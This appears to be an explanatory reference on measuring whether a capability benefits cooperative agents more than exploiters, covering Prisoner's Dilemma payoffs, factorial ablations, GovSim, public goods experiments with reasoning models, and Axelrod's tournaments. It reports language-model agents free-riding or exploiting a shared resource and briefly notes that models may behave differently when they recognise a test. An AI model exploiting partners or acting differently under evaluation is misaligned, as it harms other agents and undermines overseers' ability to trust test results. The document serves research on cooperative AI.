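# Testing whether a capability helps cooperative agents more than exploiters

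## Why ask whether a capability helps cooperative agents more?

People, firms and AI systems often deal with others whose interests only partly overlap with their own. Some look for arrangements that benefit both sides, while others try to gain at their partner's expense. Many social skills can serve either purpose. For example, an agent that reads its partner's intentions well can use that skill to find a deal that suits both sides or to exploit the partner's weaknesses. Anyone who wants AI systems to cooperate better therefore has to ask, before adding a skill, which kind of agent it would help more.

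A cooperative agent, or cooperator, is disposed to seek mutual gain, usually only if its partner does the same. An exploiter is disposed to gain at its partner's expense. The differential benefit of a capability is the payoff it adds for a cooperator minus the payoff it adds for an exploiter, in a stated population of partners.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but all of them would be better off if none did. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that funds research in this field), gives arms races and the overuse of shared resources as examples. The best-known model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point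 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting brings 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who reason this way therefore get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator also lowers the pair's total from 6 points to 5.

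The question about capabilities matters because of this mixture of shared and opposed interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges strategic situations on a scale from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Players have no reason to exploit anyone under pure common interest, and nothing to cooperate on under pure conflict. The middle of the scale is wide. If one counts only how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

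Most real partners meet more than once, and repetition changes the problem because a player can now respond to what its partner did before. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that fixes every move in the light of the earlier ones. Three simple strategies are enough for a start. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* are what their names suggest. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the player named at the left of each row collects these totals:

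| | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner. Against a constant defector it loses the first round, defects from then on, and finishes with 9 points to the defector's 14. But two tit-for-tat players make 30 points each, while two constant defectors make only 10 each. Constant defectors score very well against unconditional cooperators. Which strategy comes out ahead therefore depends partly on which strategies it plays against. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, teaches this through an interactive version of the same game.

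A player who knows which round is last loses nothing by defecting in it. Theorists often assume instead that another round follows each one with some probability *w*. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates then expects 3/(1 − *w*) points, and one who always defects expects 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Steady cooperation is at least as good once *w* reaches one half. A player might also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next, for an expected 5/(1 − *w*²) points. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only when *w* is two thirds or more. So even tit-for-tat deters exploitation only when another round is likely enough.

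### Capability and disposition

A capability is what an agent can do, whatever its aims, and a disposition is what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to deceive without tending to do so, as Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025). The distinction is standard in the field, but the terms vary. The Foundation's funding brief *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* uses "propensities" for dispositions, and its companion brief, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives "dispositions" as a synonym.

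The same skill can help both cooperators and exploiters. One example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. A cooperator can use it to recognize that an apparent betrayal was an accident, or to propose terms the other side will accept. An exploiter can use it to work out which partners will tolerate bad treatment and which lie they are likely to believe.

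Unconditional cooperation is a poor model of a cooperative disposition. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, reasoning that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas, since others can exploit it. It wants dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. Tit-for-tat comes closer to this than always cooperating does because it retaliates against defection.

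In practice, the two notions are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. An AI system that never takes advantage of its partner may be unwilling to, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. Tilli warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could be falsely reassuring. This matters when comparing cooperators with exploiters. If a tester adds a skill to an agent that was harmless only because it was inept, and the agent then starts exploiting others, the disposition to exploit may have been there all along.

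### Where the question comes from

The paper by Dafoe and colleagues makes the case for a field of research, and most of it describes skills that AI systems would need in order to cooperate. It groups them under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions (the norms, rules and organisations that give cooperation its structure). Near the end, a few pages describe how the same skills could cause harm. Understanding a target's weaknesses helps with coercion, which the paper defines as getting something from another by threats or force. An agent that has learned to send messages others believe can also send false ones. The methods that make promises credible also make threats credible, and knowing how institutions work can help someone bend them to serve a narrow interest.

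A designer also can't simply leave out the coercive skills, because cooperation often rests on punishment. A legal contract, for example, works because each party exposes itself to a penalty for breach. The authors then pose the question in nearly its current form: can researchers identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation as opposed to coercion? They suggest some candidates, which they present as conjectures. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because a listener can ignore them if they don't help it. Another is commitment that several parties make together, as in a contract, rather than commitment by one party alone. The case for cheap talk assumes that the listener can tell when the channel is harming it, which a competent deceiver tries to prevent.

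At a seminar on 10 March 2022, Clifton and Martin, two researchers connected with the Foundation, argued that it should favour skills that robustly improve social welfare over "dangerously dual-use" skills, which are useful for harm as well as for good (*Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, 2022). They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence. They said that knowing whether anyone is making such progress requires defining it rigorously and measuring it, and they described their own work on definitions and measures as early-stage.

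The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to advance cooperative capabilities, which its website still defined in May 2026 as "capabilities that lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments". It contrasts these with dual-use capabilities, such as those useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering other agents. The wide range of environments matters because almost any skill raises welfare in some environment.

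The Cooperative AI Foundation does not claim to know which capabilities pass this test, and its brief on capabilities invites research on how far differential development is possible. *Back-fire Risks*, another unit of the Foundation's course, says that it is not yet clear what differential development would look like in this field, and that researchers in practice weigh the risks each time they choose a project or decide whether to publish. The Foundation has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capabilities in 2025 and 2026. It has also listed a seminar for 5 November 2026 on the abilities of AI agents to persuade, deceive and coerce one another. One reason for the interest is that such encounters are starting to happen. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals that the Foundation issued with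 Google DeepMind and other funders in June 2026, reports that most groups of agents still work for a single owner, but that agents deployed by different owners are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure.

### Why argument alone does not settle it

For most social skills, one can argue plausibly that the skill helps cooperative agents more or that it helps exploiters more. In the ten-round game, a small change is enough to turn one argument into the other. This happens with the ability to recognise, before the first move, which of the three strategies a partner plays.

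In the hopeful version, the skill protects cooperators. A tit-for-tat player that meets a constant defector ends with 9 points. If it can spot the defector, walk away and find another tit-for-tat player, it ends with 30, a gain of 21. In the gloomy version, the skill lets exploiters profit by delaying defection. A constant defector that meets a tit-for-tat player ends with 14 points. If it recognises its partner and knows which round is the last, it can cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, for 27 + 5 = 32, a gain of 18. Cooperators therefore seem to benefit slightly more when players can refuse a partner. When they cannot, the cooperator's best use of the skill is to defect from the first round, which earns 10 points instead of 9, so its gain falls from 21 to 1 while the exploiter's stays at 18. Neither version accounts for how often each kind of agent meets the other.

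The same example shows that a skill's effect on social welfare is different from its differential benefit. When the exploiter learns to wait until the last round, its tit-for-tat partner's score rises from 9 to 27, and the pair's joint total rises from 23 to 59. The skill improves social welfare in that pairing, even though the exploiter is the one that has it. Differential benefit measures how much a skill helps the agent that has it, given that agent's disposition. If a skill makes exploiting more successful relative to cooperating, developers and users have more reason to choose agents that exploit, and the welfare gain in today's encounters may not last as exploiters become more common.

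Dafoe and colleagues offer general reasons for optimism. Their baseline hypothesis is that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on balance. They argue that gains in coercive skill largely cancel when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about level, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. The cancelling argument is good, but it depends heavily on the skill spreading widely, because nothing cancels a coercive skill that only some agents acquire. Dafoe and colleagues say the strength of their case depends on the social context and the kind of competence, and they leave the question open for research.

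Experiments have weaknesses too, and Tilli warns that results from the most popular kind, simple games, may not carry over to complicated settings. Language models respond to the wording of a game as well as its payoffs, their training data probably includes many examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. She also wrote in November 2025 that agents built on such models were not yet very strategic, which needs to be checked again with each new generation of models. She proposes studying one property of an agent at a time, across many different tasks, and using whole simulated encounters mainly to confirm predictions about that property's effects. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later conference version of the argument, adds that some properties appear only in relation to other agents. Differential benefit is one of these by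 definition, since a payoff in a game always depends on who else is playing.

Researchers have four main methods for finding out who gains from a capability. An ablation compares the same agent with and without one component, so any difference in payoff comes from that component. A round-robin tournament has every entrant play every other and ranks them by score. A population simulation lets successful types of agent multiply at the expense of unsuccessful ones, which shows how a skill changes the mix of agents over time. A test against a background population places the agent under study among others that the tester has fixed in advance, such as a group made up mostly of exploiters.

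## How is the effect of one capability isolated?

Comparing an agent with and without a capability shows how much the capability helps that agent. To learn whether cooperators or exploiters gain more, a tester has to make this comparison for both a cooperator and an exploiter, which takes four agents in all, and give them the same partners.

### Four agents and one formula

| | Without the capability | With the capability |
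|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | C | C+ |
| **Exploiter** | E | E+ |

Let *p* stand for the population mix, meaning the shares of the different kinds of agent that the tested agent may meet, and let *u*(C, *p*) be agent C's average payoff in that mix. The differential benefit is then

*D*(*p*) = [*u*(C+, *p*) − *u*(C, *p*)] − [*u*(E+, *p*) − *u*(E, *p*)]

or the cooperator's gain minus the exploiter's gain. When *D* is positive, the capability helps the cooperator more. Because *D* compares gains, it does not show who is better off. An exploiter can earn more than a cooperator both before and after, and *D* can still be positive.

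The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma again gives a simple example. The capability is recognising a partner's strategy, the cooperator plays tit-for-tat, and the exploiter always defects. This time neither player knows which round is the last, so neither can plan to defect in it.

As before, the tit-for-tat player can gain 1 point against a constant defector by defecting from the first round. It gains nothing against other partners, since it already makes 30 points with them. A constant defector that recognises a tit-for-tat player does much better. It can tell that defecting will bring retaliation, so it cooperates throughout and gets 30 points instead of 14. It carries on defecting against everyone else. Recognition is therefore worth 1 point to the cooperator for each constant defector it meets, and 16 points to the exploiter for each tit-for-tat player it meets. If constant defectors make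 up a share *z* of the population and tit-for-tat players a share *x*, with unconditional cooperators as the rest, then

*D* = *z* − 16*x*

In a population of 50% tit-for-tat players, 20% constant defectors and 30% unconditional cooperators, the cooperator averages 25.8 points a match without recognition and the exploiter averages 24.0. With recognition, the cooperator averages 26.0 and the exploiter 32.0, so the exploiter now scores higher. *D*, the cooperator's gain minus the exploiter's, is 0.2 − 8 = −7.8. It would be positive only if constant defectors outnumbered tit-for-tat players by more than sixteen to one.

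### Individual advantage and total welfare

Here too, the exploiter's new skill helps its partner. The tit-for-tat player gains 21 points and the exploiter gains 16, so the pair's total rises from 23 to 60 even though *D* is negative.

When the cooperator uses the same skill, the pair's total falls instead, from 23 to 20. The cooperator gains its extra point by denying the defector a profitable first round, which cuts the defector's score from 14 to 10. Someone who judged only by joint payoffs would conclude that recognition does more good when the exploiter has it.

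For this reason a tester should record the payoffs of both the focal agent (the agent under test) and its partners. The tester can't calculate *D* from a group total, and can't tell from the focal agent's score alone whether the agent created its gain or took it from others.

### Unilateral and universal adoption

The calculation so far assumes unilateral adoption, in which only the focal agent has the capability. For universal adoption, the comparison is between a world where all agents have the capability and one where none do.

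Suppose every player can foresee how its partner will respond to each move. A constant defector that meets a tit-for-tat player still does best by cooperating. The tit-for-tat player foresees this, so it has no reason to open with a defection, and both get 30 points. Compared with a world without recognition, the tit-for-tat player gains 21 points for each defector it meets, and the defector gains 16 points for each tit-for-tat player it meets. If defectors keep defecting against each other, the differential benefit becomes 21*z* − 16*x*, where *z* and *x* are the population shares of defectors and tit-for-tat players. In a population of only these two types, tit-for-tat players gain more than defectors once defectors exceed about 43% of the population, compared with about 94% under unilateral adoption.

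The right comparison depends on how the capability is likely to spread. The unilateral test suits a tool that one firm keeps to itself, while the universal test suits a feature that arrives in every new model. Dafoe and colleagues' argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out applies only to the universal case. In its brief on capabilities, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites research on how asymmetries between agents, including unequal skill, affect cooperation.

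### Differences and ratios

*D* is based on differences in payoff. A tester could instead compare percentage increases, and the two methods can give different results. If a capability raises a cooperator's payoff from 20 points to 26 and an exploiter's from 10 to 15, the cooperator gains more points (6 against 5), but the exploiter's percentage increase is larger (50% against 30%).

Percentage gains depend on where the payoff scale starts. If every player also receives 100 points for taking part, the gains in points stay the same, but the cooperator gains 5% and the exploiter about 4.5%, so the order reverses. Percentages are also undefined when the starting payoff is zero and misleading when it is negative, and both problems arise in some of the negotiation experiments below. They make sense where zero has a real meaning, as in population simulations that copy agents in proportion to payoff.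 Differences in points are the safer default, and readers can calculate either measure if a study reports all four payoffs.

### Adding one capability and nothing else

A tester can give a language-model agent a new capability by prompting it, for example to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. The tester can also enforce that step by adding a separate call to the model in the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent. Other options are to add a memory of earlier encounters or a channel for messages, or to train the skill into the model.

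Each method of adding a capability can also change something else. A prompt may contain useful facts or moral encouragement along with the skill. A scaffold with more steps lets the model do more computation. A message channel requires a listener, so it cannot be tested by giving it to one agent alone. Training alters the whole model, perhaps including its disposition.

One remedy is to give the control agent a dummy version of the addition, such as a text of equal length unrelated to the skill, or an extra call that only restates the rules. Another is to run all four agents on the same underlying model, as the Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents, did with its entrants. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies the effect of relationships between agents, which it varies in GovSim, a simulation of fishing in a shared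 lake. It uses a single model within each team because differences in skill alone might produce leadership, deference or exploitation.

The tester then has to confirm that the agent acquired the capability and kept its disposition. A quiz can check the capability, since an agent with recognition should correctly name its partner's strategy more often than the control agent does. The disposition is harder to check because a new capability is supposed to change behaviour. In the example, the exploiter goes from never cooperating with tit-for-tat players to always cooperating with them, but it still acts to maximise its own points. A tester who only counted cooperative moves would wrongly conclude that its disposition had changed.

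A better check pairs each agent with unconditional cooperators, which it can exploit safely, so that only its disposition holds it back. The exploiter should still defect in every round, for 50 points. The cooperator should still cooperate and get 30, although it now knows that it could get 50. If it takes the 50, its disposition has changed, but the test counts the extra 20 points from each unconditional cooperator it meets as an effect of the capability. With 30% unconditional cooperators, that false gain averages 6 points a match, thirty times the true gain of 0.2. The risk is greatest when the new capability is the ability to revise one's own strategy, since a cooperator that uses it may stop being a cooperator.

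### Capabilities that interact

Some capabilities are worth little until an agent has another one. For example, the right to refuse a partner and play a tit-for-tat player instead is useless to an agent that cannot tell partners apart. On meeting a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player ends with these points:

| | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Must play** | 9 | 10 |
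| **May refuse** | 9 | 30 |

Adding recognition raises the score by 1 point for a player that must play and by 21 points for a player that may refuse, and both measurements are correct. A factorial design captures both results by testing every combination of capabilities. With *k* capabilities, each disposition has 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, so testing three capabilities across two dispositions takes 16 cells instead of the 4 needed for one capability.

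The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, condenses such a table into one number per capability. This number is the average amount the capability adds across all the orders in which a tester could add the capabilities. If recognition comes first, it adds 1 point and the right to refuse then adds 20. If the right to refuse comes first, it adds nothing and recognition then adds 21. The Shapley value of recognition is therefore (1 + 21)/2 = 11, and that of the right to refuse is (20 + 0)/2 = 10. The two values add up to the total gain of 21.

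These averages are a reasonable way to share out credit, but they make poor forecasts, because no player in the example gains 11 points from recognition. To predict what recognition will do in a particular system, a developer needs the cells that match that system. The exploiter should also be tested in a full factorial design of its own, since it too could use a right to refuse, by turning down tit-for-tat players and looking for unconditional cooperators at 50 points each.

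### Theory of mind in simulated agents

None of the published ablations below fills all four cells. In the most tightly controlled ones, the researchers programmed the agents' reasoning themselves, so they know exactly how two agents differ. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij built agents with increasing orders of theory of mind. A zero-order agent predicts what others will do only from what they have done before. A first-order agent also puts itself in the other's position and works out what it would do there. A second-order agent also considers that the other may be doing the same to it. In rock-paper-scissors, a zero-order player whose opponent has often played paper plays scissors, and a first-order opponent predicts this and plays rock.

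de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had such agents play rock-paper-scissors and three other games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the results they report, the focal agent was one order above its opponent, and they found that a larger gap led to similar scores. In rock-paper-scissors, they averaged the results over 500 trials of 20 games each. First-order agents mostly beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents beat first-order ones by slightly less. Third-order agents had only a small advantage, and fourth-order agents had none. These are gains from unilateral adoption, and every point of them came from the opponent. The experiment shows that theory of mind can help one agent beat another, but these games give a cooperator nothing to cooperate on.

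In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), the same three researchers turned to a game with shared interests. Two agents start at the centre of a board of coloured tiles, each with a secret goal and four coloured chips. They need chips of the right colours to move, and they take turns proposing trades. Each agent's learning speed determines how much it changes its beliefs, and so its offers, in response to the other's behaviour.

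Two zero-order agents that learned slowly, but not too slowly, together gained over 400 points per game. Each could take a larger share by adjusting more slowly still, but if neither adjusted at all, they never reached a deal. A first-order agent prevented this breakdown by making offers that its partner would accept. Its zero-order partner benefited most, despite lacking the capability, and did best by not adjusting at all. Second-order agents did better, taking the larger share from first-order partners and splitting the gains about evenly with each other.

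All these agents pursued their own score, so the study did not test the same capability in an agent disposed to exploit. The closest it came was with stubborn agents, which learned slowly. When a stubborn first-order agent made the opening offer to a zero-order partner, it assumed that the partner was equally stubborn, decided that a deal was not worth the bargaining it would take, and quit with nothing. A stubborn zero-order agent in the same position usually made a profit. Theory of mind therefore harmed the stubborn agent, but this happened because the programmers made each agent attribute its own learning speed to its partner, so the result is weak evidence about exploiters in general.

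The third study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), measures both unilateral and universal adoption. Two rivals each make one offer to a third player, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. When the board and the goals stayed the same from game to game, de Weerd and colleagues obtained these average gains from negotiation:

| | Each rival's gain | Responder's gain |
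|---|---|---|
| **Both rivals zero-order** | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| **Both rivals second-order** | 14.4 | 28.1 |

When only one rival had first-order theory of mind, it gained an average of 16.8 points, compared with 14.8 for a zero-order agent in its place. (The paper gives both 14.8 and 15.0 for two zero-order rivals.) Scores vary by about 25 points from game to game, and each pairing was run 5,000 times, so the difference between two averages is uncertain by roughly half a point. The 2-point gain is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the 0.6-point loss when both rivals had second-order theory of mind may be.

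The pattern arose because each rival used its theory of mind to outbid the other, so their advantages cancelled and the responder collected the extra value. The total for all three players rose from 51.4 to 56.9 points. This supports the cancelling argument in one setting, though the result required a third party who could choose between offers. The benefit also depended on the environment. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, zero-order agents could not learn which offers would succeed and gained nothing, while a first-order agent facing a zero-order rival gained 22.0 points. As in the earlier studies, every agent had the same aim, so there was no group of exploiters to compare.

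### Communication, moral reasoning and punishment in language-model agents

With language models, a tester can remove or add one component but has less control over what else changes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim and reported two such tests on the models of the time. In GovSim's fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private and then talk, after which the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. A run lasts at most twelve months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to grazing and pollution.

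Piatti and colleagues measured the value of communication by removing the agents' conversations. They used the four models that had sustained the resource for the full twelve months in more than 10% of runs. Without conversation, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

One study tested universalisation, the habit of asking "what if everybody did that?" before acting, by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. The sentence warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups with the sentence survived four months longer and collected 29 more units of the resource than groups without it.

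That sentence gave the agents both a way of reasoning and the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also describes the instruction as including the number. Other results in the original paper suggest that the number matters. Piatti and colleagues tested each model on 150 problems about calculating the limit, and models that answered more of them correctly also sustained the resource for longer. A third condition that gave the number without mentioning what everyone does would show how much of the gain comes from universalisation.

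Both tests gave or denied the capability to every agent at once, and neither included an exploiter. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues let four agents built on GPT-4o settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the other agents talked it into taking less. That suggests communication can protect a group from an exploiter, but an exploiter could also talk the others into taking less. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to run the newcomer test with and without conversation and record the newcomer's catch separately from everyone else's.

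Punishment is a different kind of addition because it changes what agents are allowed to do. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested it in the donor game, where one player can give up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents played twelve rounds and never met the same partner twice, but they could see how others had behaved recently. The richest half survived, six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and this continued for ten generations.

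Letting agents spend resources to punish others raised scores in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but not in groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Adding an option is therefore not the same as adding a capability, since agents must also be able and inclined to use the option well. Every agent in a group had the option, and there was no comparison group of exploiters. Dispositions were also hard to hold fixed, because agents wrote new strategies in every generation, and groups with and without punishment could end up with different dispositions. The experiment measures how punishment affects a society over time, but does not separately measure its value to the agent that punishes.

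### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and decide how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents, so each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it.

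Before each round, the agents also choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions get 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend. One token buys either a reward of 1 token for another member or a fine of 3 tokens. If nobody issues fines, each member of that group makes 52 tokens a round when all contribute fully and 40 when nobody contributes. In the study, an agent counts as a free rider if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

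| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini) contributed less than the ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and may impair it. However, o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning, including their training. The only comparison within one model is between the effort settings of o3-mini. Its average contribution rose with effort, so more reasoning did not simply make it more selfish. But its payoffs fell, and at high effort they were below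 the 40 tokens that agents would have earned by contributing nothing and issuing no fines. The model also punished more relative to rewarding at higher effort.

The prompts deliberately gave the agents no goal. This suits a study of what models do by default, but it lets the agents' disposition change along with their reasoning. The four-cell design would instead give some agents a cooperative goal and others an exploitative one, and vary the reasoning effort within each group.

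Results for groups built on a single model are also weak evidence of how a free-riding model would fare among cooperators. Suppose six agents in the group with sanctions contribute everything and a seventh contributes nothing. If nobody punishes the free rider, it makes 67.4 tokens in that round, while the others make 47.4 each. If each of the six spends one token on fining it, its payoff drops to 49.4, which is less than the 52 it would have made by contributing like the rest.

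## What can a round-robin tournament show?

A round-robin tournament shows the tester how each kind of agent does against each of the others, which avoids the weakness of groups built on a single model.

### Running a tournament

The tester first chooses the entrants, which may be well-known strategies, programs written for the tournament or language models. *n* entrants form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 entrants form 276. Each pair plays a match, usually a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the tester records both players' total scores in a table with a row and a column for every entrant.

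To stop players from planning to defect in the last round, the tester can end each match at random or keep its length secret. Some strategies make random choices, so luck affects the totals. The tester can reduce this effect by running the whole tournament many times and averaging the results.

Some testers add noise, a small chance that a player's move is switched to its opposite. Two tit-for-tat players normally score 3 points each per round. After one accidental defection, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each until another accident interrupts the cycle. The ability to recover from mistakes is therefore valuable in a noisy tournament.

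The tester also decides whether entrants meet their own copies. Suppose always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat enter a tournament of ten-round games. If they meet copies, the constant defector outscores tit-for-tat by 74 points to 69. If they don't, it wins by 64 to 39, because tit-for-tat loses the 30 points it earns against its copy, while the defector loses only 10. In a large field the choice matters less, since a copy is only one opponent among many.

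The tester can rank entrants by total points or by matches won. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, so it never wins a match, while a constant defector never loses one. Counting wins makes each match zero-sum, so a test of cooperative capabilities should count points.

The rules also determine which capabilities can affect the results. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies that could not identify their opponents by name or observe other matches, so skill at judging partners by their reputation would not have helped any entrant.

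### From the payoff table to the four cells

To fill the four cells, a researcher enters all four agents in the tournament. In the earlier example of recognising a partner's strategy, with the last round unknown, the payoff table contains these rows:

| | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Cooperator with recognition** | 30 | 10 | 30 |
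| **Exploiter** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Exploiter with recognition** | 50 | 10 | 30 |

To find an agent's average payoff, the researcher multiplies each payoff in its row by the share of the population using that column's strategy, then adds the results. With equal shares, the capability raises the cooperator's average from 23.0 to 23.3 and the exploiter's from 24.7 to 30.0, so the differential benefit is 0.3 − 5.3 = −5. The researcher can repeat the calculation for any other mix of these three strategies without running another match.

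A ranking isn't enough to tell whether a capability helps cooperators more than exploiters, because two tournaments can produce the same ranking but opposite answers. Suppose 90% of the population always defects and the other two strategies make up 5% each. The averages become 11.1, 12.0, 12.2 and 13.0, so the four agents rank in the same order as before. But the cooperator now gains 0.9 points and the exploiter gains 0.8, so the differential benefit is slightly positive.

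The four test agents also play one another. To measure unilateral adoption, the researcher should leave out each agent's scores against opponents that have the capability. Otherwise the result applies to a population in which the capability has already begun to spread.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the method famous. He reported his first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The entrants he recruited, mainly experts in game theory, submitted 14 programs, and he added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used throughout this reference.

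Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would each have earned 600 points. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504, the runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276. Axelrod classed the top eight programs as "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They all averaged at least 472 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew these results. Axelrod again added a random program, but this time he kept the match lengths secret. He drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won again. Axelrod concluded that it did well because it was nice, retaliated promptly, forgave afterwards and was easy for others to understand.

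He also found that a program's scores against five of its opponents predicted about 98% of the variation in overall scores. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the contest with the surviving code and got about 96% with the same five. Using a small panel of opponents saves money when every move requires a paid call to a language model. But these five were representative of one particular field, so a tester with different entrants would have to choose a new panel.

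### Format, entrants and luck

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that tit-for-tat owed its success to the design of the tournaments. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They took the payoff table from the first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and had the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the contests, the original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had finished sixth won 25%.

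The payoff table makes this result less damaging than it sounds. Nice programs made about 600 points against one another, so a few points decided most finals. Against tit-for-tat, both of the programs that overtook it scored 600 and left it with 595, exactly the scores that result from cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting in the last two. The new format rewarded this last-minute defection, which Axelrod's second tournament discouraged by hiding the match lengths.

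The choice of entrants mattered more. The order of the eight nice programs depended largely on two weaker programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against each of them, and most of the other nice programs scored far less. If those two opponents are left out of the averages, tit-for-tat falls from first place to eighth, with 490 points a match, and the program that originally came third moves to first with 515.

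Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit-for-tat came last, and this ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a noisy 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points. Matches won is a poor criterion here, because a player can win a match by making both sides worse off, but Rapoport and colleagues consider it as reasonable as points and note that most sports use it. They also suspect that tit-for-tat would lose its lead if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were much larger, though they did not run that tournament.

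The reruns by Knight and colleagues address part of the criticism, at least for the second tournament. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the 25,000 reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so a different winner in 1980 would not have been very surprising. A few extra entrants, though, would probably not have changed Axelrod's result. When Knight and colleagues added every possible group of one to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

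A very different field of strategies can change the ranking in a round-robin tournament. When the original entrants played in a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Machine-learning methods had produced 11 of the 15 strategies above it. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, partly because many entrants knew of its earlier success and designed programs that would cooperate with it.

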